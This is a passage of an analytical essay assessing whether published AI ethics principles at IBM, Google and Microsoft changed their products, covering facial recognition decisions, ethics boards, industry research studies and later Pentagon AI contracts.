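IBM gave up little revenue by leaving the facial recognition market. CNBC reported that the business brought in no significant revenue, according to The Express Tribune. The technology also had a poor reputation. Consumer Reports noted when IBM left that Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had found that its software made errors on almost 35 percent of darker-skinned women and less than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men. IBM was also defending the Illinois lawsuit over its collection of Flickr photographs. Any company might have wanted to leave a small, troublesome business, and leaving during the protests would win it praise. *IBM takes a stand on race and bias* gives a more generous account, arguing that IBM gave up some sales and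 combined a moral position with a practical one.

The exit may have mattered more for its effect on competitors. Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, called it the boldest step yet by a big technology company against discriminatory uses of the technology. Within days, Amazon suspended police use of its face-comparison software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until there was a national law. Amazon later extended its suspension indefinitely, and both policies were still in force in 2023. IBM's announcement probably made it harder for Amazon and Microsoft to do nothing, although the protests put pressure on all three companies.

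### The police products before the letter

IBM's earlier work for the police is a harder test of its principles. Type Investigations' *IBM used NYPD surveillance footage to develop technology* (2018) reports that New York's police gave IBM access to camera footage of thousands of people without their knowledge. By 2012 IBM was using the footage to develop a way to search for people by features such as age, hair colour and skin tone. Rick Kjeldsen, one of the researchers, recalled that they "were certainly worried about where the heck this was going."

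The police department said it had told its testers not to use the skin-tone search and had stopped using the software in 2016. Around the end of that year, IBM offered it an upgraded version that could also search by ethnicity. The department said it rejected the upgrade because of that feature. Kjeldsen doubted that the police had been so reluctant about the earlier searches, since IBM would not have developed them without a customer's interest.

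A police department said it had refused ethnicity search because the feature might look like racial profiling, but IBM went on to sell it. In 2017, the year it published its first principles, IBM released Intelligent Video Analytics 2.0, which let users search body-camera footage for people tagged "Asian", "Black" or "White". When reporters asked IBM about racial profiling in 2018, it replied that it had been one of the first companies to adopt principles for trust and transparency.

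Such searches also have legitimate uses. Campus police at a California university said the software's search features had helped them trace two suspects in a sexual assault case. But IBM did not explain when it considered a search by skin tone or ethnicity acceptable, and its principles gave no guidance on this.

IBM withdrew its video analytics product from marketing in April 2019, in a website notice that drew little attention. Type Investigations' *IBM withdraws video analytics surveillance product following media scrutiny* (2019) reports that IPVM, a surveillance-industry website, blamed bad press and poor sales. The bad press included coverage of a 2012 sale to Davao City in the Philippines, where Human Rights Watch had already found evidence that local police were complicit in death squads. IBM would not say whether it had looked into the human rights risks before the sale. The product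 that came closest to racial profiling had been off the market for more than a year when Krishna wrote to Congress.

### The Home Office contract

In 2023 IBM signed a £54.7 million contract for a national biometrics platform with the British Home Office, the ministry in charge of policing and immigration. Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* reports that the project was to start with fingerprints, then add face matching for immigration and finally for the police. The contract runs for five years, with options for up to three more, according to UKAuthority's *Home Office picks IBM for biometrics matcher*.

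The platform uses one-to-many matching, which compares a photograph of one person with a database of many. In September 2020 IBM had described this as the type of facial recognition "most likely to be used for mass surveillance, racial profiling" and other abuses. *IBM Says U.S. Should Adopt New Export Controls on Facial Recognition Systems* (Shepardson, 2020) reported that the company asked the US government to restrict exports of such systems to repressive regimes.

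IBM said the contract was consistent with its 2020 commitment. Its spokesman told Wilding that the platform helps police and immigration officers identify suspects and cannot take in video, which they would typically need to pick faces out of a crowd. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International argued that no one-to-many facial recognition is compatible with human rights law. That claim is very broad, since it would also rule out searching a database for a missing child.

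IBM is right about the wording, since a platform for one ministry isn't general-purpose software. The contract notice also describes IBM's task as providing the infrastructure and integrating the matching software, which may come from another supplier. But few people who read in June 2020 that IBM was leaving facial recognition would have expected it to build a face-matching platform for the police three years later.

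The contract is more consistent with IBM's earlier policy than with the tone of Krishna's letter. In its paper on precision regulation and facial recognition, IBM accepted police use of face matching if police published regular reports on it and had people check the results, but wanted to forbid mass surveillance and racial profiling. IBM seems to have held roughly this position throughout. In 2020 it gave up a product that brought in little revenue, and in 2023 it accepted a large contract that its announcement had not ruled out.

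### How much credit the principles deserve

All six decisions came after the company had published its principles, so they differ mainly in how much the company gave up and how well something other than its principles explains the decision.

| Decision | Cost to the company | Other likely reasons | Credit due to the principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google refuses credit-scoring deals (2020) | A share of a market it expected to be worth billions a year | Discrimination law | Strong |
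| Google blocks 13 emotion labels (by 2021) | Small | Doubtful accuracy | Some |
| Microsoft restricts voice imitation (2021) | Two years' delay and fewer buyers | Fear of lawsuits and scandals | Some |
| Microsoft withdraws emotion recognition (2022) | Unknown, but it had existing customers | Weak science and a proposed EU law | Some |
| IBM refuses fever and mask detection (2020) | One client's request | Possible plans to drop the product | Weak |
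| IBM stops selling general-purpose facial recognition (2020) | Little revenue | Inaccuracy, a lawsuit and the protests | Weak |

Google's record looks best partly because its ethics staff told reporters more. They described the market Google had given up, the vote and the policy that followed, whereas IBM's board gave its reason for refusing the deal but not the deal's size.

### The refusals nobody hears about

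The companies' own ethics chiefs described the vetoes in the Reuters story, and they had an incentive to choose examples that made their boards look good. These cases show that the boards could reject projects, but not how often they did. Ethics chiefs are much less likely to tell a reporter about projects that a board approved despite serious objections. IBM's statement to Wilding about the Home Office contract, for example, does not mention whether its ethics board reviewed the deal.

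Companies also have reasons not to publicize refusals. A client may want its request kept private, and sales staff may not want to advertise that IBM or Google turns customers away. The true number of refusals could therefore be much higher than the published number.

Microsoft staff have submitted over 1,900 cases for Sensitive Uses review since 2019. Microsoft said in 2023 that it had declined to build and deploy some AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. But Microsoft's latest account of the programme divides the cases by technology and industry, not by outcome, so outsiders cannot tell whether it refused 1 percent of them or 10 percent.

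Even a refusal rate would be hard to interpret. A low rate could mean that reviewers approve nearly everything, or that staff know the rules and drop bad ideas before submitting them. To tell the difference, outsiders would need the reasons for individual decisions, with clients' names removed if necessary. Google's explanation of its credit-scoring ban comes close, and a company could publish such explanations every year without revealing any client's secrets.

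### What became of the boards and teams

Microsoft cut its entire ethics and society team in early 2023, when it laid off around 10,000 people. The team had studied the possible harms of AI and advised product groups on how to apply the company's principles. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) describes a leaked recording in which executives told the team that Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, wanted OpenAI's technology in Microsoft's products as quickly as possible. Scott now leads the company's Responsible AI Council with Smith.

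Microsoft replied that it had been moving this work into its product and design teams, and that hundreds of its employees still worked on AI ethics. Meta gave a similar explanation after disbanding its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people in September 2022. This explanation has some merit, because an adviser inside a product team sees problems earlier than a central team that reviews the finished design. But the adviser may report to the manager who wants to launch the product.

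Other companies made cuts in the same months. Twitter dropped its ethical AI team shortly after Elon Musk took over, and Amazon laid off the ethical AI team at Twitch, its streaming service. The *Financial Times* reported that Google had also cut responsible AI jobs, though Google called the report inaccurate and said it was still investing in these teams.

Microsoft cut the people who advised its product groups but kept its formal reviews, which have since grown. The Sensitive Uses team received more than 450 cases in the year to June 2026, up from an average of roughly 240 a year. More than 30 percent of the new cases involved AI agents or similar tools. Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features that year. Much of the increase must come from Microsoft making more AI products, so it doesn't show that the reviews have become stricter.

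Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes the Sensitive Uses team's work as "hands-on counseling", which suggests that most cases end with advice on how to go ahead. The case studies from 2026 fit this description. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings, went through a Sensitive Uses review before its release. It needs the user's permission to send or change anything, and it refuses requests to evaluate an individual employee's performance. Some employers would probably have paid for such evaluations, so leaving them out costs Microsoft some revenue, even if only a little.

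IBM kept its board and renamed it the Responsible Technology Board, with a remit that includes other new technologies such as quantum computing. According to IBM, the board's co-chairs now compare governance to the brakes on a car, which they say are not there to stop the company and "give us the ability to drive faster". A board that sees its job this way may still improve many products, but it has little reason to publicize the ones it stopped.

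Five years after the board was founded, IBM published a review of the board's influence. It lists policy papers, research, training for more than 600 suppliers and a catalogue of over 60 AI risks, which is now part of the governance software IBM sells. It does not mention any refusals, including that of the fever cameras.

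## What studies of companies and developers have found

To learn how companies with AI principles usually behave, researchers have searched company websites, interviewed and surveyed people who build AI and, much less often, run experiments. This evidence is meant to be more representative than a handful of publicised refusals.

### What 24 companies put in place

De Laat searched the web for anything the 24 companies in his study had published by early 2021 about putting their principles into effect. He found nothing from seven of them: Apple, Samsung, Deutsche Telekom, Sony, Kakao, Unity and Affectiva. Unity's inclusion is surprising, because it was one of the few companies whose principles ruled anything out.

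| Area | What the company had introduced | Companies out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Nothing concrete | 14 |
| Governance | More diverse teams | 2 |
| Governance | An internal ethics committee | 5 |
| Governance | A committee and outside advisers | 3 |
| Training and software | Neither | 12 |
| Training and software | Training or teaching materials only | 4 |
| Training and software | Software tools only | 3 |
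| Training and software | Both | 5 |

The 14 companies with no concrete governance include the seven that published nothing. The five with only an internal committee were all large: Google, Microsoft, IBM, Intel and Facebook. SAP, Salesforce and DeepMind also had outside advisers. De Laat took this as a sign that the biggest companies were not very willing to give outsiders influence.

Google, Microsoft and IBM were far ahead of the rest on software. IBM offered the widest choice of fairness measures and about ten techniques for reducing bias, which work by adjusting the training data, the training itself or the finished model's predictions. Google led in protecting models and their data from attackers. Some of the smaller efforts were also practical. For example, Salesforce's software let customers mark a field such as race as protected, then warned them if another field was a stand-in for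 it.

A web search can't distinguish a company that did nothing from one that didn't publicise what it did, and de Laat saw signs of internal discussion at some of the silent companies. A search can also overstate a company's efforts, because the company may release a free toolkit without using it on its own products. But a company that publishes principles to gain trust has good reason to publicise the follow-up too, so I would guess that most of the 14 had little to report.

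### Why companies adopt principles

De Laat studied companies that had already committed themselves. *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices* (Ahmed and Jia, 2024) covers a broader група of 8,734 companies that held an AI patent or had posted at least five AI-related job advertisements in 2019. Six research assistants searched the companies' official websites for AI principles and found them at 125 companies, or 1.4 percent.

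The share is low partly because most of these companies were private firms or startups that did hardly any AI research, and partly because the assistants counted only English texts. Still, only a small minority of companies published any AI principles, so those with famous lists are unusual.

Ahmed and Jia asked why companies publish AI ethics principles, since following them can mean hiring ethics staff, delaying launches and losing ground to less careful rivals. They suggest that companies do it to attract AI scientists, who are scarce and can easily change jobs, and many of whom care about the effects of their work.

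To test this, the researchers counted each company's job advertisements for AI specialists with a PhD over the previous three years. A one-unit increase in this demand, measured on a logarithmic scale, was associated with 22 percent higher odds of having principles. This is a modest difference, equivalent to raising a company's chance of having principles from 5 percent to about 6 percent.

The details fit the explanation fairly well. Deep learning is the technique behind most recent progress in AI, and its specialists were in the shortest supply. The link was strong for them, but there was no clear link for other AI scientists. Companies that published more research with universities, where most work on responsible AI takes place, were also more likely to have principles, but companies with more AI patents were not.

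But this is a correlation, based on 496 observations of companies with public financial data. Ahmed and Jia adjusted for size, revenue, research spending and industry. Even so, a company that hires many deep-learning researchers probably also gets more press attention and makes more controversial products, either of which could lead it to publish principles. Another possible explanation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that doing AI research makes a company more aware of the harm AI can do. When they added the number of AI papers to their model, demand for deep-learning scientists remained the better predictor.

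If companies publish principles to attract scientists, the principles could draw applicants without affecting products, but scientists are better placed than most readers to notice a broken promise, and they can leave. Google withdrew from bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon contract in October 2018, a few months after publishing its principles, and said the work might conflict with them. Ahmed and Jia link the withdrawal to staff protests over Google's earlier drone work. On this account, principles should have less effect when AI scientists become easier to replace.

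Recruitment can't be the whole explanation, since IBM seems to have written its lists mainly for clients.

### Inside the ethics teams

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The interviewees described their lack of authority as an obstacle to applying the principles. Their colleagues were usually friendly about the work, but few interviewees could require a product team to change anything.

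Launch dates were the first obstacle. Product managers controlled the time and money, and they resisted suggestions that would delay a release. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained a model, when changes were expensive. Reviews went much better when they started at the design stage, but companies seldom made this compulsory. A director at one large company told the interviewer that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company, including his part of it, for racial bias in its algorithms.

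Companies also judged staff by numbers such as revenue or monthly users, and fairness is hard to express that way. When one interviewee recommended a fairness toolkit, engineers asked him, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?", and there was often no answer. An intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged had to look for proof that it would lose more money by ignoring a harm than by slowing its product down, but he never saw proof that strong. The company kept reorganising its teams, so the same intern had three bosses in three months. The reorganisations also broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on.

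Some ethics staff learned to avoid the vocabulary of the principles. Kate, a doctoral student who had held ethics roles at several companies, very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. This seems to have worked for her, but with this approach a principle could influence a product without anyone on the product team hearing of it, which makes the influence very hard to trace.

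Ali and colleagues describe all this as decoupling. They say it can also happen when staff follow a policy faithfully, for example by completing every review, but the products don't change. They think AI ethics is especially prone to this form because its results are hard to measure. They also cite a survey in which 80 percent of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented.

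Speaking up could also be risky. One man who had started his company's ethics work left because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel launches and had no protection if he did. Interviewees said the pressure often fell hardest on women and people of colour, who were often the most committed to the work.

The sample is small and probably unusual. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Frustrated people may have been keener to talk, which would make the findings too bleak. But the people with the worst stories may have been the ones who had signed agreements. The interviews are good evidence of how principles fail to influence products, but they don't show how often this happens.

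### What developers say about themselves

Surveys reach more people and produce much more positive results. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025), in *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. Of the 307 who had experience developing AI, about 68 percent said they "often" or "always" considered ethics principles in their work, and about 12 percent answered "rarely" or "never".

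I would not put much weight on the 68 percent. The researchers recruited people through online forums and Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, so people interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond. Few people like to admit that they ignore ethics. Someone can also "consider" a principle and still launch the product unchanged.

Privacy was the principle most familiar to the developers surveyed, 92 percent of whom knew it at least somewhat, and the one they applied most in their work. It is also covered by the oldest and strictest laws. Developers who knew more about ethics principles reported considering them more often, but so did those who knew about the American government's 2023 order on AI safety and those who expected regulation to do good. People who care about ethics probably read about all these things, so the survey can't show that knowing a principle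 changes what anyone does.

Baldwin and colleagues asked about a general list of nine principles drawn from academic work. They did not ask whether respondents had read their own employer's list, so the survey can't show what companies' own principles achieve.

### A review of 161 studies

The broadest summary of this research, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), covers 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. Most of them used interviews (106 studies, with an average of 27 participants), while 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work and question them about it, and only two were controlled experiments.

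Deng and colleagues found that practice has improved. In studies from before 2022, many developers had never tested a system for bias. Those who did test usually acted on their own initiative or after a scandal, and one study found that staff had been told to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities". Since 2023, many more interviewees have described regular fairness tests at their companies. Some companies count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

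In early studies, few practitioners knew about the free toolkits that impressed de Laat, IBM's AI Fairness 360 and its equivalents from Microsoft and Google. In newer studies, teams use such tools to audit products and adapt the tools to their own work. This is the best evidence that responsible AI software has, after several years, reached daily practice.

People who use fairness tools do not always use them well. In one study, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked results to justify calling a model fair. In another, participants tried to remove bias against women by deleting the column for sex, although a model can often infer sex from the other columns.

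More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give ethics work lower priority than other AI development, and recent studies mention this as often as early ones. Teams are short of staff and have to fit evaluations into timetables that others set, and several studies report burnout. Startups have even fewer resources. More than 100 studies also describe the available guidance as too abstract or too general for the job. One, a survey of over 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, found that companies struggled to apply guidelines published by big technology companies.

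The review also describes what persuades managers to pay for responsible AI. Practitioners recommend making the work easier, pointing to long-term profit and reputation, showing that customers want it, and citing current or expected law. At some companies, work on explaining AI decisions gained support after customers asked for it. The company's own published principles are not among these arguments, and practitioners seem to expect regulation or customer demand to persuade managers more when budgets are at stake. Principles may still have an effect earlier, because several interviewees first realised that the subject mattered when their employer introduced an internal policy.

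The evidence of progress mostly comes from comparing different people in different years, and researchers may have found better-informed volunteers as the field grew. One study avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously, though the study recorded only their impressions. The number of studies that mention a problem is also a poor measure of how common it is, since people who are asked about obstacles will name some. Only nine of the 161 studies included anyone from Asia.

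Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft has both principles and a toolkit of the kind the review covers. All nine had published studies that qualified for inclusion. They therefore know the field well, but also have an interest in concluding that it has made progress. Their finding that companies under-fund the work is easier to trust, because it doesn't make Microsoft look good.

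### Is there a gap to close?

Most of these researchers describe companies as setting principles at the top and then facing obstacles in applying them to products. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, think this is too simple. They interviewed 14 people who work on AI systems for detecting or preventing human trafficking. Unlike a typical product team's work, theirs had a mainly ethical purpose, but they still disagreed about what responsible design required.

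One reason is that developers make ethical choices that they think are technical. For example, a team might train a system to find trafficking victims by looking for certain features in online escort advertisements. But the same features occur in advertisements by people who sell sex by choice, so the system could expose those people to the police. The team may record this as a data quality question and never send it to an ethics review.

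This point is fair and applies to commercial products too. A lender's choice of what counts as a "bad risk" has ethical consequences long before anyone measures fairness. But there is still a gap between principles and practice. When a company promises to name its data sources and then refuses, we can't explain the refusal by saying its engineers understood the promise differently.

### An experiment with a code of ethics

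Unlike interviews and surveys, an experiment can separate the effect of a text from the effect of working for the kind of company that writes one, because the researchers decide at random who sees the text. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. It used the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for people in computing.

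Each participant imagined starting work as a lead developer at a fictional company. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. Everyone then considered the same 11 dilemmas, such as whether to take work data home on a personal drive, and for each chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

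The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 answers, among students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that made diesel cars pass emissions tests they should have failed. Of the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics, 21 said they would write the cheating software, as did 21 of the 56 who didn't see it.

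A news story may have influenced the students more than the code did. Nineteen of them mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards, and none of those had agreed to write the software, whereas 12 of the other 44 had. The researchers didn't randomly assign who knew about the scandal, so students who follow the news may just be more careful people. But the result fits the history of medical ethics, where scandals also led to much of the change in practice.

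McNamara and colleagues found no effect, but their study was too small to rule one out. With about 50 professionals in each group, the code of ethics would have had to change roughly one answer in five for a standard test to distinguish its effect from chance. On a question about collecting user data, answers differed between the groups by about 16 percentage points among students and about 9 among professionals, but neither difference was statistically significant.

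The comparison group had read that their company cared about strong ethical standards, which is close to what many corporate AI principles say. The experiment therefore tested whether a detailed code adds anything to a vague statement of values, and it can't show whether the vague statement itself had an effect. Nobody in the experiment had a boss, a deadline or a colleague who might object. Under those pressures, a code might matter less because employees have more to lose by following it, or more because they can point to it when refusing an order.

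### Codes of conduct in other industries

Researchers have studied corporate codes of conduct, which long predate AI principles, for decades without agreeing on whether they work. *The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, by Kaptein and Schwartz, attributes the conflicting results to different definitions of the key terms, poor data and methods, and too little theory. For example, two researchers can correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same company if one counts a code as effective when employees know it and the other only when misconduct falls.

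McNamara and colleagues cite similarly conflicting results from experiments and surveys that use hypothetical decisions. Six of these studies found fewer unethical choices where there was a code of ethics, and two found no significant effect.

A later study, Kaptein's *Toward Effective Codes* (2011), examined a code's content, how often and how well the company communicates it, and whether senior and local managers build it into the organisation. Together with the existence of a code, these factors explained 32 percent of the variation in how much unethical behaviour people had observed. The existence of a code explained very little by itself, and under some conditions a code made things worse. This agrees with the meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cited.

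This research mostly covers misconduct by individuals, such as fraud or taking bribes, which a company usually wants to stop. AI principles are supposed to restrain the company itself, and the managers who would have to enforce them often want to launch the product. If a code has so little effect even when it serves the company's interests, a bare list of AI principles will probably have less.

### How to measure the effect on a product

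None of these studies shows whether a published principle changed a product. Ahmed and Jia know when companies published their lists, but not what those companies sold afterwards. The interview studies describe what happens to products, but the people interviewed were also dealing with laws, customers and bad publicity. McNamara and colleagues controlled who saw the text, but their participants weren't building anything.

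Comparing companies before and after they published principles wouldn't be enough to show that the principles changed practice. Several of the largest developers published theirs within about two years of each other, while European privacy law was becoming stricter and protests against their products were growing. Any improvement in those years could have several causes.

An experiment inside a large company could separate the effect of its published principles from that of the rest of its review process. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team, which handles about 450 cases a year, would be a good place for it. The company could randomly assign each new case to one of two review forms with the same legal and safety questions. One form would also require reviewers to name the published principle that the project was most likely to break and explain in writing why it should go ahead anyway. Outsiders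 who didn't know which form the reviewers had used would then record whether Microsoft refused, restricted or changed the product.

If reviewers normally refuse or seriously restrict 5 percent of projects, and the extra question doubles this to 10 percent, the experiment would need about 430 cases in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At Microsoft's current rate, collecting them would take a little under two years. A third form could quote a more specific rule, such as IBM's promise to name major data sources, to test whether specific principles change more decisions than vague ones.

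The experiment would measure the effect of requiring reviewers to use a principle, which is different from the effect of publishing one. Microsoft's reviewers already know its principles and would still remember them in the half of their cases where they don't have to use them, so the difference between the groups would probably understate the effect.

Researchers could use archived web pages to test whether publishing principles changes what companies do. Ahmed and Jia dated each company's principles by their first appearance in the Internet Archive, which also keeps past versions of product pages and terms of use. A researcher could choose one type of product, such as face analysis, and record what each vendor sold and which uses it prohibited every year from 2014. If vendors tended to add restrictions soon after publishing principles, while vendors that had not yet published any added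 none in the same years, that would suggest the principles had some effect. The evidence would be weaker if the restrictions had started first, since a company may publish principles to announce what it has already decided.

The shortage of AI scientists can't serve as a natural experiment for testing whether principles change products. It may push companies to adopt principles for reasons unrelated to any particular product, as such an experiment requires, but the same scientists also build the products and could make them safer or riskier even if the company had no list of principles.

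The archive study would take time but could be done from public records, though it would miss every product that a company dropped before launch. The experiment would include those products, but a company would have to give outsiders access to its reviews and let them publish the result even if its principles had made no difference.

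## Principles that were rewritten, dropped or issued anew

Without such an experiment, outsiders can watch what a company does when a principle becomes expensive to keep. The company can accept the expense, break the principle or rewrite it. A rewrite is easy to overlook because the company can then do what the old text ruled out without breaking the new one. Military contracts are a good place to look, since they can be very large and Google's 2018 principles dealt with them directly.

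### Project Maven and what followed

Under Project Maven, the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage as part of its targeting work. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's involvement, and several resigned. Management initially stood by the contract but then decided not to renew it, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. The dispute led to Google's list of applications it would not pursue, which ruled out weapons whose principal purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

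As well as giving up Maven, Google withdrew that October from the bidding for the $10 billion Pentagon contract. It might have lost anyway, because it said that parts of the work went beyond the government certifications it then held. The protest left Google wary of American defence work, by Nolan's account. But in December 2022 the Pentagon chose it as one of four suppliers under a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion in total. The 2018 list did not forbid this, because Google had said that it would keep working with the military in areas other than weapons.

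### Google removes the pledge

In February 2025 Google removed the explicit pledge on weapons and surveillance from its website. It cited global competition in AI and called for companies and governments to cooperate on AI for national security, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

If other countries' armed forces adopt AI quickly, a democracy whose best developers refuse to help may become less safe. This is a serious argument, but Google was already free to help with a lot of military work. It gave general national security reasons and did not identify which of its old refusals had become a problem.

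Google's current principles call for human oversight, testing, safeguards, and alignment with international law and human rights. Compliance with these is much harder to check than compliance with the old list, under which a single contract to build a weapon would have shown a breach. A critic would now have to know how closely people supervise a system and how much supervision Google considers enough, and will not be able to find this out if the system runs on a classified network.

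Military contracts followed. In May 2025 Google Cloud announced that it was authorised to handle secret and top secret work. Two months later the Pentagon hired Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI on contracts worth up to $200 million each (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses from logistics to "warfighting".

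The dates suggest, but don't prove, that Google deleted the promise so it could do this kind of work. If so, the 2018 list had some force, because a company has little reason to delete a promise that doesn't restrict it.

### The agreement of April 2026

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work. The Information, a technology news site, broke the story. Reuters relayed it on 28 April in *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) but could not verify the terms. But on 1 May the Department of War, as the Defense Department is now called, listed Google among eight companies with agreements covering its classified networks.

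Under the terms reported in The Jerusalem Post, the Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The two sides agree that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons without proper human control. However, Google has no right "to control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions, and must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Google described the agreement as an amendment to an existing contract.

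Experts told Fortune that the "should not" clause does not oblige the Pentagon to do anything. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use its models for certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and that Google's had no such guarantee. He added that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, so other clauses might undo the guarantee. By September 2026 The Intercept had obtained OpenAI's contract for classified networks and was still waiting for Google's.

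The old list might not have ruled this out. Gemini, the model the Pentagon uses, is a general-purpose system. Injuring people is not its principal purpose, even if an officer uses it to help choose a target, so Google could have argued that it was complying with the entry on weapons. The surveillance entry would have caused more trouble, because it referred to internationally accepted norms, whereas the contract refers to what is lawful. American agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers, and an AI system could combine it into a detailed picture of someone's life. Legal experts told Fortune that this amounts in practice to mass surveillance.

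Google's 2018 list covered only what the company would not sell to customers. Google could argue that an elected government should decide how to use its own tools, as long as it obeys the law. That is a reasonable objection to giving a supplier a veto over military operations, but the list did not give Google one.

### What refusing cost Anthropic

Anthropic had also taken one of the $200 million contracts, but it would not accept the "all lawful purposes" wording. According to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, the company refused to remove prohibitions already in its contract. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and told the armed forces and all defence contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

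Anthropic's refusal is a clearer case than any of Google's of a company accepting losses to keep a principle. The potential losses had also grown much larger since 2018, when Google could walk away from Maven and lose little else. By 2026, a company that refused could also lose its business with every defence contractor. This helps to explain why Google signed, but not why it removed its pledge a year before the government blacklisted Anthropic.

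The limits Anthropic defended were in a contract, which probably mattered because the Pentagon had to ask Anthropic to remove them and Anthropic had to answer. Google could edit its own web page without asking anyone.

OpenAI said publicly that it supported Anthropic's limits, then signed its own deal. Some customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

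### The second protest at Google

Google's staff protested again, with less success. More than 560 of them published an open letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, the day before the deal became public, and about a thousand had signed by early May. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the American military and would keep doing so. It said publicly that it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

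Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, told Fortune that staff now have less influence because layoffs have weakened their position and companies hope AI will replace some engineers. She said Google also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, which made it harder for staff to organise. A DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues had not heard of the deal. This is consistent with Ahmed and Jia's suggestion that companies publish principles partly to attract scarce scientists.

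A Google director resigned in June, which Collins (2026) reported under the headline *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind who had publicly called the deal "Shameful", published an essay on his resignation in July, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. He says he fought the agreement from the inside and proposed a framework of limits and oversight for government contracts, but nobody at Google evaluated it.

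Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left DeepMind on 20 October after three years. She had been on leave since Google signed its Pentagon contract. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, stresses that she objected to current military contracts, not speculative dangers. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the interviews, reports that she told the BBC she was in principle barred from criticising Google for the rest of her life. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who had resigned earlier that month, said that Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon was using its AI. If agreements like the one Liguori described are common, the number of public complaints is a poor measure of how many employees object.

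Google's management says the principles still apply. The company told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable-use policies and its AI principles, and that employees can raise concerns safely. Turner writes that Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, insisted that the principles "haven't changed". If he meant since 2018, he was wrong about the text, because the version in force since 2025 omits the earlier refusals on weapons and surveillance. He may have meant that the 2025 version hasn't changed, or that the values behind the text haven't, but employees can't hold Google to values it has not written down.

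### IBM replaces "AI" with "technology"

IBM changed its text more quietly. Its "Responsible Technology" page has no date, but it can't be older than October 2024, because it mentions Granite Guardian, a safety model first released that month. The page does not withdraw the older *Principles for Trust and Transparency*, which were still on IBM's website in 2026, where IBM says it "continues to follow" them. Both texts therefore appear to apply. A client can fairly rely on one of the older promises until IBM retracts it, though someone who reads only the newer page would not know that the promise exists.

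| Subject | Older text | Current page | Effect on checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | AI is to "augment, not replace, human intelligence" | Technology is to "augment human capabilities" | Harder |
| Data | Clients own their data and insights, and IBM uses the data only as agreed | Collection, sharing and use of data should be "responsible" | Harder, but it covers more people |
| Training | IBM will make clear the major data sources and the training methods | Information about development should be available to "relevant stakeholders" | Much harder |
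| When AI is in use | IBM will make clear when and why it applies AI | Users should know when they are interacting with an AI system | Easier for users |
| Explanations | IBM supports policies that ensure people get them | AI systems should provide them | Easier |
| Bias | IBM continually tests its systems | AI systems should operate fairly in their intended context | Harder |
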